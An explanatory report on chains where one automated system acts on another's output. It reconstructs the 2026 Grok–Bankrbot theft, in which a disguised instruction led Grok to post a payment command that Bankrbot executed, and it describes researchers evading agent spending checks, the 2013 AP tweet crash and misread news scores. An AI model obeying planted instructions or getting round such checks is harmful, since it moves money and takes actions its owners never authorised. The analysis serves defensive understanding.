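# Attacks on AI outputs that automatically trigger other systems

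## What happens when one automated system acts on another's output?

Many organisations let one computer system act directly on another's output. For example, one program scores a news item for its tone and a second trades on the score, or a detector flags a connection as hostile and a firewall cuts it off. Often nobody checks the output before the second system acts. This saves time, but it also lets an outsider who can influence the first system's output trigger the second system's action without breaking into the second system.

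### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

On 4 May 2026 someone used this route to take 3 billion tokens of DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, from a wallet belonging to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, a bot from a firm called Bankr, made the transfer. It carries out cryptocurrency transactions when users ask for them in ordinary language, and a public post on X is enough to trigger one. Reports valued the tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* put the figure near $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

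CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest reconstruction, in four steps. The attacker first identified a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet that expanded what the wallet could do; BeInCrypto reported that the attacker had sent it there as a gift. The attacker then posted a disguised payment instruction on X. Grok decoded it and replied publicly in plain English, tagging Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The attacker's post was gone by the time CryptoSlate looked for it, so its exact wording is known only from second-hand accounts, but the transfer is recorded on the public ledger.

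Bankr gives a wallet to every X account that deals with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. A post from Grok's account therefore counted as an order from the wallet's owner, so the theft involved no stolen password or private key (the secret code that authorises payments from a wallet). Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to keep one language model from passing planted instructions to another. A rewrite of the software dropped this block, and Bankr added a stricter one after the theft.

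0xDeployer said that Bankr had recovered 80% of the money and would discuss the rest with the DRB community. A group called the DRB Task Force called the affair outright theft and said, as BeInCrypto reported, that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. But the group also gave the figure as 80%, and since it disagreed with Bankr on other points, this makes 80% the best-supported figure. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gave a range of 80% to 88% and cautioned that official statements had not fully confirmed it. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K* (2026), published on the day of the theft, reported that Grok's wallet had received everything back in other cryptocurrencies, but the dispute over the remaining 20% counts against that.

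Newer language models appear harder to fool in this way. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Grok transfer offline, along with 95 other reported incidents, and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on each. None of the five repeated the Grok mistake, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much weaker model, did. But the number of runs was small, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% to 20%. A better chatbot also would not have fixed the other half of the fault, which was that a payment bot moved money because of a public post.

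### From input to effect

The theft passed through six links, and the same six turn up wherever one machine acts on another's output.

| Link | What it is | In the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whatever the first system takes in, such as a post, a news item or a sensor reading | The attacker's post on X |
| Model | The program that turns the input into a judgement or a text | Grok |
| Output | The resulting score, label, message or command | Grok's public reply |
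| Trigger | A rule by which one system's output starts another system's action | A post from an account that tags the bot counts as that account's order |
| Downstream system | The system that acts on the output, such as a broker, a payment service or a firewall | Bankrbot |
| Effect | What changes as a result | The tokens leave the wallet |

The chain works the same way whether the "model" is a language model, a statistical scorer or a one-line formula.

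The trigger is the easiest link to overlook because it is usually added for convenience, to save users a second click. Without the trigger, Grok's reply would have been just an odd post on a social network. CryptoSlate located the weakness in "the handoff from language to authority", which fairly describes what a trigger does.

A checkpoint is a point in the chain where a person or an independent test can refuse the action. Bankr's old block on Grok's replies was a crude checkpoint. Chains can be much longer than this one, because one system's action often changes the next system's input. For example, a sale lowers a price that another program reads. A chain's coupling depth is the number of consecutive automatic steps, with no checkpoint, between an input that outsiders can influence and an action that is hard to undo.

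### Why small faults turn into accidents

The best-known theory of such chains comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. As *Beyond Normal Accidents* summarises it, two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, together determine how prone a system is to accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow borrowed the term "tight coupling" from mechanics, where it means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *when accidents are normal*). In a chain of software, it means that one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is little chance to intervene.

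What happens when one automated system acts on another's output depends largely on time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US government health agency, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once started. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are tightly coupled.

Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* is roughly that something in a large system is always slightly wrong, such as a worn valve, an outdated setting or a permission that is too wide. If the system has slack, the fault sits in a queue until somebody notices it. In a tightly coupled system, the neighbouring part acts on the fault at once. If the system is also complex, two or three such faults can combine in a way that nobody has seen before. The operators don't understand the problem at first, and their response may make it worse.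 By the time they understand it, the harm has spread. Extra safety devices don't reliably prevent this, because each adds connections of its own. Princeton University Press's description of the book gives Chernobyl as the example, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the work of Perrow and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed. The Grok theft fits this description. Decoding a puzzle is ordinary work for a chatbot, and Bankrbot is meant to send tokens on plain-language requests. An inspector who tested each system alone might well have passed both.

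In another respect the theft fits Perrow's theory badly. The coupling was tight, but the interaction was no surprise, since Bankr's programmers had foreseen it and then lost the protection in a rewrite. That looks more like poor maintenance than an inevitable accident. Perrow himself allowed that some industries, such as air traffic control, had loosened their systems over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions, rightly it seems, that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of how its parts actually interact.

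### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can corrupt the chain at four places.

An attacker can feed a system false evidence that it is designed to act on, which Wang and Saxena (2026) call information injection in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. For example, the attacker might invent a report of a chief executive's arrest and post it where a trading agent collects its news. A trading agent is a program built on a language model that reads market data and news and decides on orders. The attacker in their study can only post, and the agent breaks none of its own rules by acting on the report, because its instructions tell it to treat news as evidence. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence that examines only the content can distinguish the fake from a genuine report of the same form. A defence can distinguish them by using provenance, meaning verifiable information about where a message came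 from, or the state of the market as the agent sees it. The argument is strongest in the first minutes, before other outlets have had time to confirm or deny the story.

The input can also contain hidden instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The disguised payment order to Grok is an example. More than a year earlier, Willison (2025) had pointed out in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* that Grok appeared to search strangers' posts for every answer it gave, and had called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks. A false headline and a hidden instruction may arrive in the same post, but they need different defences, because a filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch a headline that only makes a false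 claim.

An attacker can exploit an automated system by tampering with a measurement it relies on, without writing any persuasive text. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a price update on Hydration, a blockchain platform that lends against collateral. The platform then valued a small deposit at billions of dollars, and its lending rule, working as designed, let the attacker borrow about $2.23 million against it.

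Finally, an attacker can bypass the model and forge or hijack its output channel. In the same way, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and announced explosions at the White House. The agency's editors couldn't catch the false report, however careful they were, because it never passed through them.

These categories overlap in practice. The theft of May 2026 was a prompt injection against Grok, but at Bankrbot's end it looked more like a hijacked channel, because a genuine account issued an order that nobody with a right to the wallet had wanted. In a longer chain, the first system's corrupted output becomes false evidence for the second, and a defender who monitors only the first point of entry will miss it.

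Attackers also have different aims. The thief in the Grok case took money straight from the wallet, but attackers can also profit indirectly. In Wang and Saxena's example, the attacker sells a stock short (a bet that its price will fall), publishes false bad news and buys the stock back after the agents have sold. Other attackers want to cause disruption, for instance by making an automatic defence block a company's real customers. A third aim is to suppress an action, so that a fraud alarm doesn't go off or a purchase isn't made. Suppression is probably the hardest to detect, because it leaves no transaction to investigate. Wang and Saxena's measure of success includes it, since they count any change from the order the agent would otherwise have placed, even when a purchase becomes no trade.

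### Attacks and accidents

In an attack, unlike an accident, somebody intends the effect or at least the corrupted output. Most of the harm recorded so far has come from accidents. Wang and colleagues collected 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action that an AI agent chose caused harm or served an attacker. Of the 72 that did damage in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of 89 demonstrations by researchers on commercial products were prompt injections.

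That ratio is limited evidence about markets and insurers, because only ten of the 199 incidents concerned payments or trading. The most common harm in real use was lost data, typically after a coding agent deleted the wrong thing. The catalogue also depends on public reports, so it would not include a manipulation that nobody noticed.

An accidental payment can look almost exactly like a theft. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its operator estimated the loss at $450,000, more than twice the value of the Grok transfer, and reports described the payment as an error. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses the two cases together and notes that either payment can be judged by its amount or recipient, without establishing what anyone intended.

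Accidents are evidence about attacks because a bad output fires the trigger in the same way whatever produced it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts errors, wrong beliefs and malicious instructions into a single category of failure because they all spread through the same links between agents. No attacker was behind the faulty software that traded on Knight Capital's behalf in 2012, but the case is among the best evidence of how hard it can be for a firm to stop its own machines. The Grok theft shows how little may be possible afterwards. The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them quickly, and what was recovered came back through public pressure, not through any control in the payment system.

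Accidents are a poorer guide to how well a safeguard will withstand attack, because attackers can look for ways around it. Wang and colleagues tested checks on agents' actions, such as lists of permitted recipients and caps on spending. Across five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with such a check in place. When the researchers kept the checks but changed the form of the harmful action to evade them, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. The gap is large, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because the researchers wrote evasive versions for only some of the scenarios.

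## What caused the market fall after the hacked AP tweet of 2013?

The forged Associated Press tweet is probably the best-known case of an attack on one output moving a whole market. The fall is well documented, but there is much less evidence about its cause. Writers often cite the case as proof that trading programs read the news and sell before anyone checks it, but no regulator appears to have named a firm whose program sold because of the tweet.

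### Six minutes on 23 April

On Tuesday 23 April 2013, the week after the Boston Marathon bombing, hackers took over the AP's verified Twitter account and posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The account had 1.9 million followers, according to O'Rourke's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013). *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports about 4,000 retweets in less than a minute, while R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015) gives the same number for the first five minutes. A study quoted in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) found that several users were asking within 60 seconds whether the report was true.

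Most of the timings come from three press reports. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) used data from Nanex, a market research firm. *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) gave Bloomberg's index levels. *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013), a Reuters story in The Fiscal Times, gave the trading volume in E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index.

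| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:07:50 pm | The false tweet appears. The S&P 500 stands at about 1,578. |
| About 1:08:05 | The first high-frequency trading firms react. |
| By 1:08:50 | Twitter users are already asking whether the report is true. |
| 1:09 to 1:12 | More than 620,000 E-mini contracts change hands. |
| By 1:10 | The S&P 500 reaches its low of 1,563.03. |
| About 1:13 | The index is back where it started. |

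The AP announced within minutes that hackers had taken over its account, and the White House confirmed that there had been no explosions. The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average returned to its earlier level four minutes after the fall, while Bloomberg reports that the S&P 500 recovered in three minutes. The Dow had lost roughly 1%, which was 143.5 points according to R&D World and about 145 according to Bloomberg.

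Reuters explained the $136 billion figure in *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (Daily Maverick, 2013). The S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes, and its companies were worth about $14.6 trillion, so their value dropped by about $136.5 billion. This was a brief paper loss for investors who held their shares, and they ended the day about 1% richer because the market rose overall. Investors who sold near the bottom lost money, including those whose standing orders sold automatically, but nobody seems to have worked out how much.

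The exchanges' automatic trading pauses did not take effect. At the time, trading in most shares paused only after a fall of 10% within five minutes, and Exxon Mobil, Apple, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft each lost only about 1%. The exchanges had set this limit for much larger crashes.

### The hackers and the money

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed the attack, according to a news report cited in *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015). In March 2016, US prosecutors unsealed charges against two alleged members, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* mentions only "a prominent media organization", but CTV News' *US indicts 3 members of Syrian Electronic Army for hacking* identifies it as the Associated Press.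 Prosecutors said the group usually used spear-phishing, or targeted emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. The Washington Times (2018) reported that prosecutors had obtained an indictment in May 2018, before the time limit on some charges ran out, and that both men were still at large.

No public evidence shows that the hackers traded on their hoax. Someone who had sold the index short just before the tweet and bought it back at the low would have made almost 1% in under three minutes. The Justice Department's announcement did not allege any such trading, although it did accuse Dardar of extorting money from other hacked businesses with a third man, Peter Romar. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* called it an open question whether the hackers meant to disturb the market. They may only have wanted to embarrass a Western news agency, with the crash as a side effect.

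Some traders gained. Rick Fier, who directed share trading at Conifer Securities, told Bloomberg that he had bought during the fall and sold nothing. New Statesman's *Never in the history of written communication* argues that even a program that believed the hoax could have avoided a loss if it sold first. It would have sold near the old price and could have bought back near that price once the market recovered, roughly breaking even. If the story had been true, it would have made a profit. The likely losers were slower traders who had reacted to the falling price. If this is right, and if a firm's program did start the fall, that firm had little reason to change the program.

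### Three ways in which machines may have contributed

A program could have read the tweet and sold, because the tools for this existed. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold versions of their news in which individual words carried a score for tone, and a trading program could add up the scores. Since 2009, StreamBase had also let trading firms feed tweets into their programs. Gandel describes these services and reports an estimate by Chris Malloy of Harvard that nearly a third of high-frequency firms (firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second) were considering whether to use sources such as news articles. Some programs therefore probably took in the tweet, but this is only evidence that they could have sold because of it. Nobody has published an order that came from a program reading the tweet.

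Programs could also have reacted to the falling price rather than to the news. The simplest example is a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell if a share falls to a set price. Traders told Bloomberg that such orders might have deepened the fall. Some more elaborate programs sell when they detect that others are selling. Others compare the price of index futures with the prices of the shares and trade on the difference, which spreads a fall from one market to the other. The evidence for this explanation is what traders said and general knowledge of how such programs work. Four very different companies had near-identical losses, which fits this explanation, but investors' fear for the president's life would explain those losses about as well.

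A stop-loss order is triggered by a fall in price, so it doesn't depend on Twitter. Once the first few people or programs had sold on the false report, the lower price affected systems that had never processed the report.

Finally, a program could have withdrawn its offers to trade. Some firms make money by posting prices at which they will buy and sell. When news makes those prices doubtful, they quickly cancel their offers before faster traders can take the outdated prices. With fewer buyers left, each sale lowers the price more, so modest selling can cause a steep fall.

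The most direct evidence concerns this third behaviour. Eric Hunsader, who ran Nanex, told Gandel that 20% of the market's trading volume had disappeared in 20 seconds, presumably meaning offers to trade. Traders in bond futures told Reuters that the gap between buying and selling prices had widened sharply. Not all of this was automatic. Paul Sacks, a gold trader in New York, took down all his bids and offers himself because "I wanted to know why something unusual was going on".

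Even a sensible safeguard can add to the withdrawal. Rogow (2013) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that some firms' programs had compared the tweet with other verified sources, the location of related tweets and movements in the wider market. When nothing confirmed the report, automatic switches stopped these programs from trading, and the firms avoided the crash. This is the best evidence from 2013 that corroboration from a second, independent source can protect an individual firm. But a firm that stops trading also stops buying, so the market as a whole may fall further.

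### Who sold first?

Rogow's article of 6 May makes the fullest case that programs reading the news caused the fall. Rogow blames a program that searched trusted sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The firm running it might have been quite small, because the technique was old and cheap. One programmer said that any computer science graduate could have built one in less than a day, and an executive at the software company DataArt said that testing a new trading idea cost about $10,000, down from $1 million. On this account, the small firm only had to place enough orders to trigger trading by larger firms that follow momentum.

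Rogow presents the keyword program as known fact, but the article contains no trading records and names no firm. His sources were programmers and traders who explained what would have been technically easy. He also acknowledges that nearly two weeks after the crash, regulators had not identified any firm.

Hunsader thought people made the first sales. According to his data, high-frequency firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. Most algorithms also responded only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. In his view, the programs may have detected the bad news without selling on it, then left the market faster than usual once the selling began. His account is somewhat more credible because he publicly criticized high-speed trading and wanted regulators to act, yet didn't blame the algorithms for starting the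 fall.

Still, either a person or a slow program could account for the 15 seconds. A person at a screen can read one line and press a button in that time. A program might take as long if it checked Twitter only every few seconds or waited until many users had repeated a claim. Rogow's informants had in mind a small firm without the fastest connections, and its program might well have been that slow.

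Sources also disagree about when the selling began. The blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* used price charts to argue that it started about two minutes after the tweet, and therefore doubted that the tweet caused it. The two timings may describe different things. Hunsader measured the first reaction of fast traders, while a chart shows when the fall becomes visible. Reuters' count of heavy futures trading also begins only at 1:09. A gap of a minute or more would have given people plenty of time to sell. Coincidence is still not a good explanation, because the market recovered as the agency and the White House denied the report.

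Traders gave mixed accounts of whether people believed the tweet. "No human believed the story," Fier told Bloomberg. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, suspected that programs reading headlines had started the selling and that others had then joined in. But he had taken the report seriously enough to call a client two blocks from the White House, who could see that nothing was wrong. Art Nolan, a futures broker on the Chicago trading floor, got calls from customers who had seen the AP's report and wanted confirmation. Fier's claim was therefore too broad, but these witnesses describe people checking the story, and none of them says he sold because of it.

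*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* places less weight on whether the sellers were human. It argues that investors of every kind trusted the agency's name and the verified account enough to act without checking, and that a single tweet could have had such an effect only because traders reacted to one another. This explanation of how the selling spread is plausible, but the paper presents a mathematical model with the crash as a motivating example, and it doesn't trace who placed the orders.

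### Karppi and Crawford's analysis

The main academic study of the dispute is *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, by Tero Karppi of the University at Buffalo and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research. They analysed commentary on the crash and concluded that its speed and the secrecy of trading algorithms make its cause difficult to establish. Karppi told the University at Buffalo (2015) that outsiders know roughly how such algorithms work but can't find out what a particular one did.

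According to a summary in The Wire's *Collidoscope*, Karppi and Crawford found two kinds of explanation in the commentary. In one, a service such as Dataminr analyses tweets as they appear and turns them into signals that traders or their programs can act on. In the other, the trading program scans Twitter directly and places orders at once. The first process has an extra step where someone could hold back or label a doubtful report, which matters to both attackers and defenders.

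Emmett Kilduff, chief executive of the data company Eagle Intel, told Carrier Management (2013) that his firm would have passed the tweet on but marked it as a rumour. He also pointed to signs of forgery in the wording, including its capital letters and the phrase "Barack Obama", since AP's style was "President Obama" or "Obama". A rumour label helps only if the downstream system takes account of it, and a forger can copy AP's style.

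Karppi also rejected the common description of the crash as a system failure, and told R&D World that the algorithms had worked as designed. His own evidence cannot establish this if nobody outside the firms knows what the algorithms did. He may well be right, however, and the crash would then fit the pattern of accidents in which no component breaks.

### What regulators established

Regulators were in a much better position to find the cause, because they can demand trading records. After the larger flash crash of May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start of the fall to one seller's program, which sold 75,000 E-mini contracts without regard to price or time. On the day of the 2013 hoax, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher said the agency was looking into it. A week later, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said the episode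 showed the need to examine automated trading, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013).

Neither agency appears to have published a comparable reconstruction. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation paper issued that September, five months after the hoax, mentions it only once, citing "recent media reports". The paper asks trading firms how far their systems use social media and whether they verify what they find there. Its list of recent disruptions in automated trading includes the 2010 crash, Knight Capital and several exchange breakdowns, but not the hoax. According to Flanagan (2013), in *Futures Industry Responds To CFTC Concept Release*, the Futures Industry Association replied by describing the many risk controls and safeguards its industry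 already used. One control the CFTC had asked about was a check on whether incoming data are reasonable, but a check that looks for impossible prices would not detect a false headline that seems plausible.

Most likely, some people or programs sold on the report, other traders withdrew their offers, and programs that follow prices caused much of the remaining fall. The evidence for the last two steps is reasonably good, though mostly indirect. The evidence for the first step isn't strong enough to show whether a keyword program or a few frightened people selling quickly were responsible.

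The crash proves that one forged message from a trusted account could move the whole US share market before the account's owner could deny it, without the attackers interfering with an exchange or a broker. The fall may not have required a program to read the message, so measuring how strongly such programs move prices requires cases where the signals they received are on record.

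## Do news-reading programs move prices when a story is false or misread?

RavenPack sells software that scores news items for relevance and tone so that trading programs can use them. It later re-scored its old stories with better software, and three economists compared the two sets of scores to see how share prices moved when the original scores were wrong. The wrong scores did move prices, but only by tiny amounts, and most of the effect disappeared within about two minutes. False stories have moved prices far more, in one case by 76%, but people usually passed those stories along, and it is rarely clear how much trading programs contributed to the price change.

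### How a story becomes a score

RavenPack's fast service started in April 2009 and covered the Dow Jones Newswire, a news service for traders and investors. As von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) explain in *First to “Read” the News*, RavenPack's program identifies the companies an article mentions and gives each one a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company scores 100 if it plays an important part in an event whose type the program recognises, such as a takeover or a share buyback. If the company's name is in the headline but the program can't identify the type of event, the score is between 90 and 100. A bank that only advises on a takeover gets about 20. The program also scores the article's tone from 0 (bad news) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (good news).

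Subscribers' computers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears, so a program can trade on a score before the news begins to affect the price. The fastest trading firms react to price changes much more quickly than that, but they have to wait for the price to change.

RavenPack recommended that subscribers keep only articles with a relevance of 90 or more. On average, share prices moved in the direction of the tone score after such articles and did not react to the others, which supports this advice. A subscriber might therefore set a rule to buy when relevance is at least 90 and the tone is positive. In the terms used for the Grok theft, the score is the output and this rule is the trigger. Outsiders can't see these rules, so researchers have to infer from prices and trading volumes whether programs acted on a score.

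The service is much larger now. WRDS's *Ravenpack*, a page from a data service for researchers, lists more than 40,000 sources, including social media, which gives outsiders many more places to plant a story than a single newswire did. The data also include a rating of each source's trustworthiness, which a subscriber could use as a rough check on where a story came from.

### Separating the score from the news

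If a company announces a buyback and its shares rise, the score may have contributed nothing, because people who read the announcement might have bought the shares anyway. The ideal test would be to withhold the scores of randomly chosen articles. Von Beschwitz and colleagues used RavenPack's corrections as a substitute.

RavenPack released new versions in 2011 and September 2012, each better at recognising companies and judging how relevant an article was to them. It ran every version on articles going back to February 2004. The researchers treated the newest version's score as the best estimate of an article's true relevance, and the older version's score as what subscribers had received. This gave them three groups of articles to compare.

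| Group | Score that subscribers received | Score from the newest version | Expected price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly scored | 90 or more | 90 or more | Fast and lasting |
| Missed | Below 90, or company not recognised | 90 or more | Slower, but just as large in the end |
| False alarm | 90 or more | Below 90, or company not recognised | Fast, then reversing |

A false alarm arose from a press release of 23 May 2012, which announced that the software company NetSuite had named another firm, SPS Commerce, its partner of the year. The news mattered little to NetSuite, and the newest version of the news-reading program gave it a relevance score of 20. But NetSuite's name was in the headline, and the version in use at the time gave it a score of 96 and rated its tone as positive. NetSuite's shares rose at once, then lost part of the gain after 30 seconds. The whole movement was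 less than 25 cents on a share worth about $45.

The method has two weak points. The newest version also makes mistakes, so some "false alarms" may have been relevant. For the first 17 months, subscribers received scores from a predecessor of version 1.0. The researchers could not obtain that predecessor, but RavenPack described it as very similar to version 1.0.

### What the wrong scores did

For about 30 seconds, prices reacted to false alarms much as they did to correctly scored articles. They then began to reverse, and most of the movement had disappeared after about two minutes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues suggest that programs traded on the score and that people corrected the price once they had read the article, which would take a fast reader about 30 seconds.

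To measure this, the researchers compared false alarms after April 2009 with articles that the same software would have misjudged before the service existed. They chose this comparison because, even before 2009, prices moved more after articles the software would have misjudged than after other articles with low relevance. Once the service was running, prices moved as much as 0.56 basis points further in the direction of the tone score in the first five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so this is about half a cent on a $100 share.

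The statistical evidence that scores push prices is stronger than the evidence that prices then fully reverse. Between six seconds and two minutes after the article, prices moved back by an estimated 0.66 basis points, but this figure was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the small number of false alarms, which is reasonable, and the average price path does show the reversal.

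A larger set of articles allowed a second test. While the service was running, subscribers received correct scores for 314,570 relevant articles and missed 7,342. The two kinds of article were about equally important, since before 2009 prices and trading volumes had reacted to both by nearly the same amount. If programs were using the scores, prices should have reacted faster to the correctly scored ones. The researchers measured speed as a share:

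speed = |r₁| / (|r₁| + |r₂|)

Here r₁ is the price change from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and r₂ is the change from six seconds to 120 seconds after it. The vertical bars mean rises and falls count alike. For example, a share that moves 0.02% in the first period and 0.08% in the second has a speed of 20%. The researchers chose five seconds because a program can react that quickly, but a person can hardly read an article, decide and trade in that time.

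The average speed was 13.2%, and it was 1.3 percentage points higher for correctly scored articles than for missed ones. The share of two-minute trading volume that fell in the first five seconds averaged 5.8% and was 0.5 percentage points higher for correctly scored articles. Early price movement also followed the tone score more closely for these articles, which suggests that programs were buying on good scores and selling on bad ones.

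In the first five seconds after a correctly scored article, the cost of trading also rose more than after a missed one, and each dollar traded moved the price further. The likely reason is that firms offered to trade fewer shares or charged more because some traders already had the score, a much milder form of the withdrawal that traders described after the AP hoax. *First to 'read' the news* (2015), a shorter article about the study, leaves open whether faster price adjustment is worth making shares harder to trade.

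Correctly scored articles might simply be easier for both people and programs to understand, which could explain all these differences. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated each comparison for February 2004 to March 2009, when nobody could have traded on the fast scores, and found no significant differences. They also compared how quickly prices responded each year. The gap between correctly scored and missed articles was near zero before the launch and grew afterwards. The before-and-after evidence is weaker for trading volume, where the change was only marginally significant.

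Traders also seem to have taken the tone score's accuracy into account, since prices followed it more strongly in industries where it had predicted price movements well over the previous six months. That is sensible, but it makes a source with a good record a more valuable target for an attacker.

The study's 2015 draft warned that the distortions might make markets less stable, but the final version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), calls them small and quickly corrected. According to CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a summary for investment professionals, the 2018 version had already described the market as "quite resilient" to such errors. CAIA added that a better program could use those 30 seconds to profit from other programs' mistakes.

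In the later versions, scores also had the greatest effect on prices when the article was a press release. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) wrote that press releases are timelier and easier for a program to interpret, whereas the 2020 version says the software is particularly good at seeing through their positive spin. Under either explanation, the finding matters for security because press releases are among the easier news items to forge.

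### False stories that reached the market

RavenPack's false alarms were almost certainly true stories that the software had misread. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner studied stories that were themselves false, using share-promotion articles that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had prosecuted as fake. Trading in small companies' shares increased and their prices moved temporarily, but the articles had no effect on large companies' share prices.

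False or misread stories can also move the share prices of large companies, as the following cases show. Unlike the promotional articles, most of these stories were dramatic and reached traders through channels they trusted.

| Case | Price movement | What people did | What was automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, August 2000 | Shares fell by about 60% | A forger wrote a press release, a distributor's staff sent it out and journalists repeated it | No known step before the trading |
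| United Airlines, September 2008 | Shares fell by as much as 76% and closed down 11.2% | An employee of a financial information company posted an old story as new | Google News indexed the story |
| Vinci, November 2016 | Shares fell by 18.28% | A forger wrote a press release and two journalists published its contents | No known step except electronic delivery |
| Pentagon image, May 2023 | The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% | People posted and shared a fake picture | An image generator probably made the picture |
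| Tariff headline, April 2025 | The S&P 500 swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3% | People posted a false headline and news organisations repeated it | No known step before the trading |

In all five cases in the table, programs probably placed many of the orders, or at least carried them out, but nobody appears to have shown that a program started the price movement by reading the story.

Mark Jakob forged a press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, because he had sold its shares short and was losing money after the price rose. He had worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases, and knew how to make a forgery look like a client's announcement. In it, he claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company was restating its profits and that regulators were investigating it. Internet Wire's staff sent the release out,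 news services repeated it, and Jakob made roughly $240,000 before the authorities caught him. The fraud took place almost nine years before RavenPack's fast service began, so it did not depend on a service of that kind.

The United Airlines case was an accident, and it has the clearest automatic step. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed it in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. On 7 September 2008, a 2002 Chicago Tribune article about the bankruptcy of United's parent company apparently appeared in a list of popular stories on a Florida newspaper's website. It seems to have had no date linking it to 2002. A Google News program found the article and added it to search results. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company came across it while looking for recent bankruptcies, and at about 10:53 sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for financial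 professionals.

United's shares had closed at $12.30 on the previous trading day. They started to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, three minutes before a headline about the article appeared on Bloomberg News terminals. The Nasdaq exchange stopped trading in the shares at about 11:07, but by then they had recovered to around $8. The halt came too late to limit the fall, though it gave investors time to read the denials. When trading resumed at 12:30, the price was near $11.25.

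The employee could have stopped the error by reading more closely, since the article mentioned a share price of 97 cents while the shares were trading at around $12. A program that compared the two figures could also have caught it. It is uncertain how much programs contributed to the selling. The four minutes between the summary and the sharp fall seem long for a news-reading program, but they are enough for a person to read the story. The fall itself was fast enough to suggest automatic selling. Lei and Li (2010), cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that investors traded aggressively and more often, but not in larger amounts. These investors used a type of order that lets a trader buy or sell on several exchanges at once. Software commonly sends such orders, but a person may have decided to place them.

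The damage also lasted much longer than 30 seconds. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's shares would have cost without the false story, using the movements of the overall market, other airlines and the oil price. The shares reached that level only on the seventh day. The researchers' model explained only about 40% of the shares' usual variation, but after three trading sessions the price was still too low for the model's ordinary error to be a likely explanation. Shares in four other large US airlines, which the article was not about, fell by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their worst. In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (2011), the same researchers reported that thin trading, the financial crisis and investors' dislike of uncertainty did not explain the delay.

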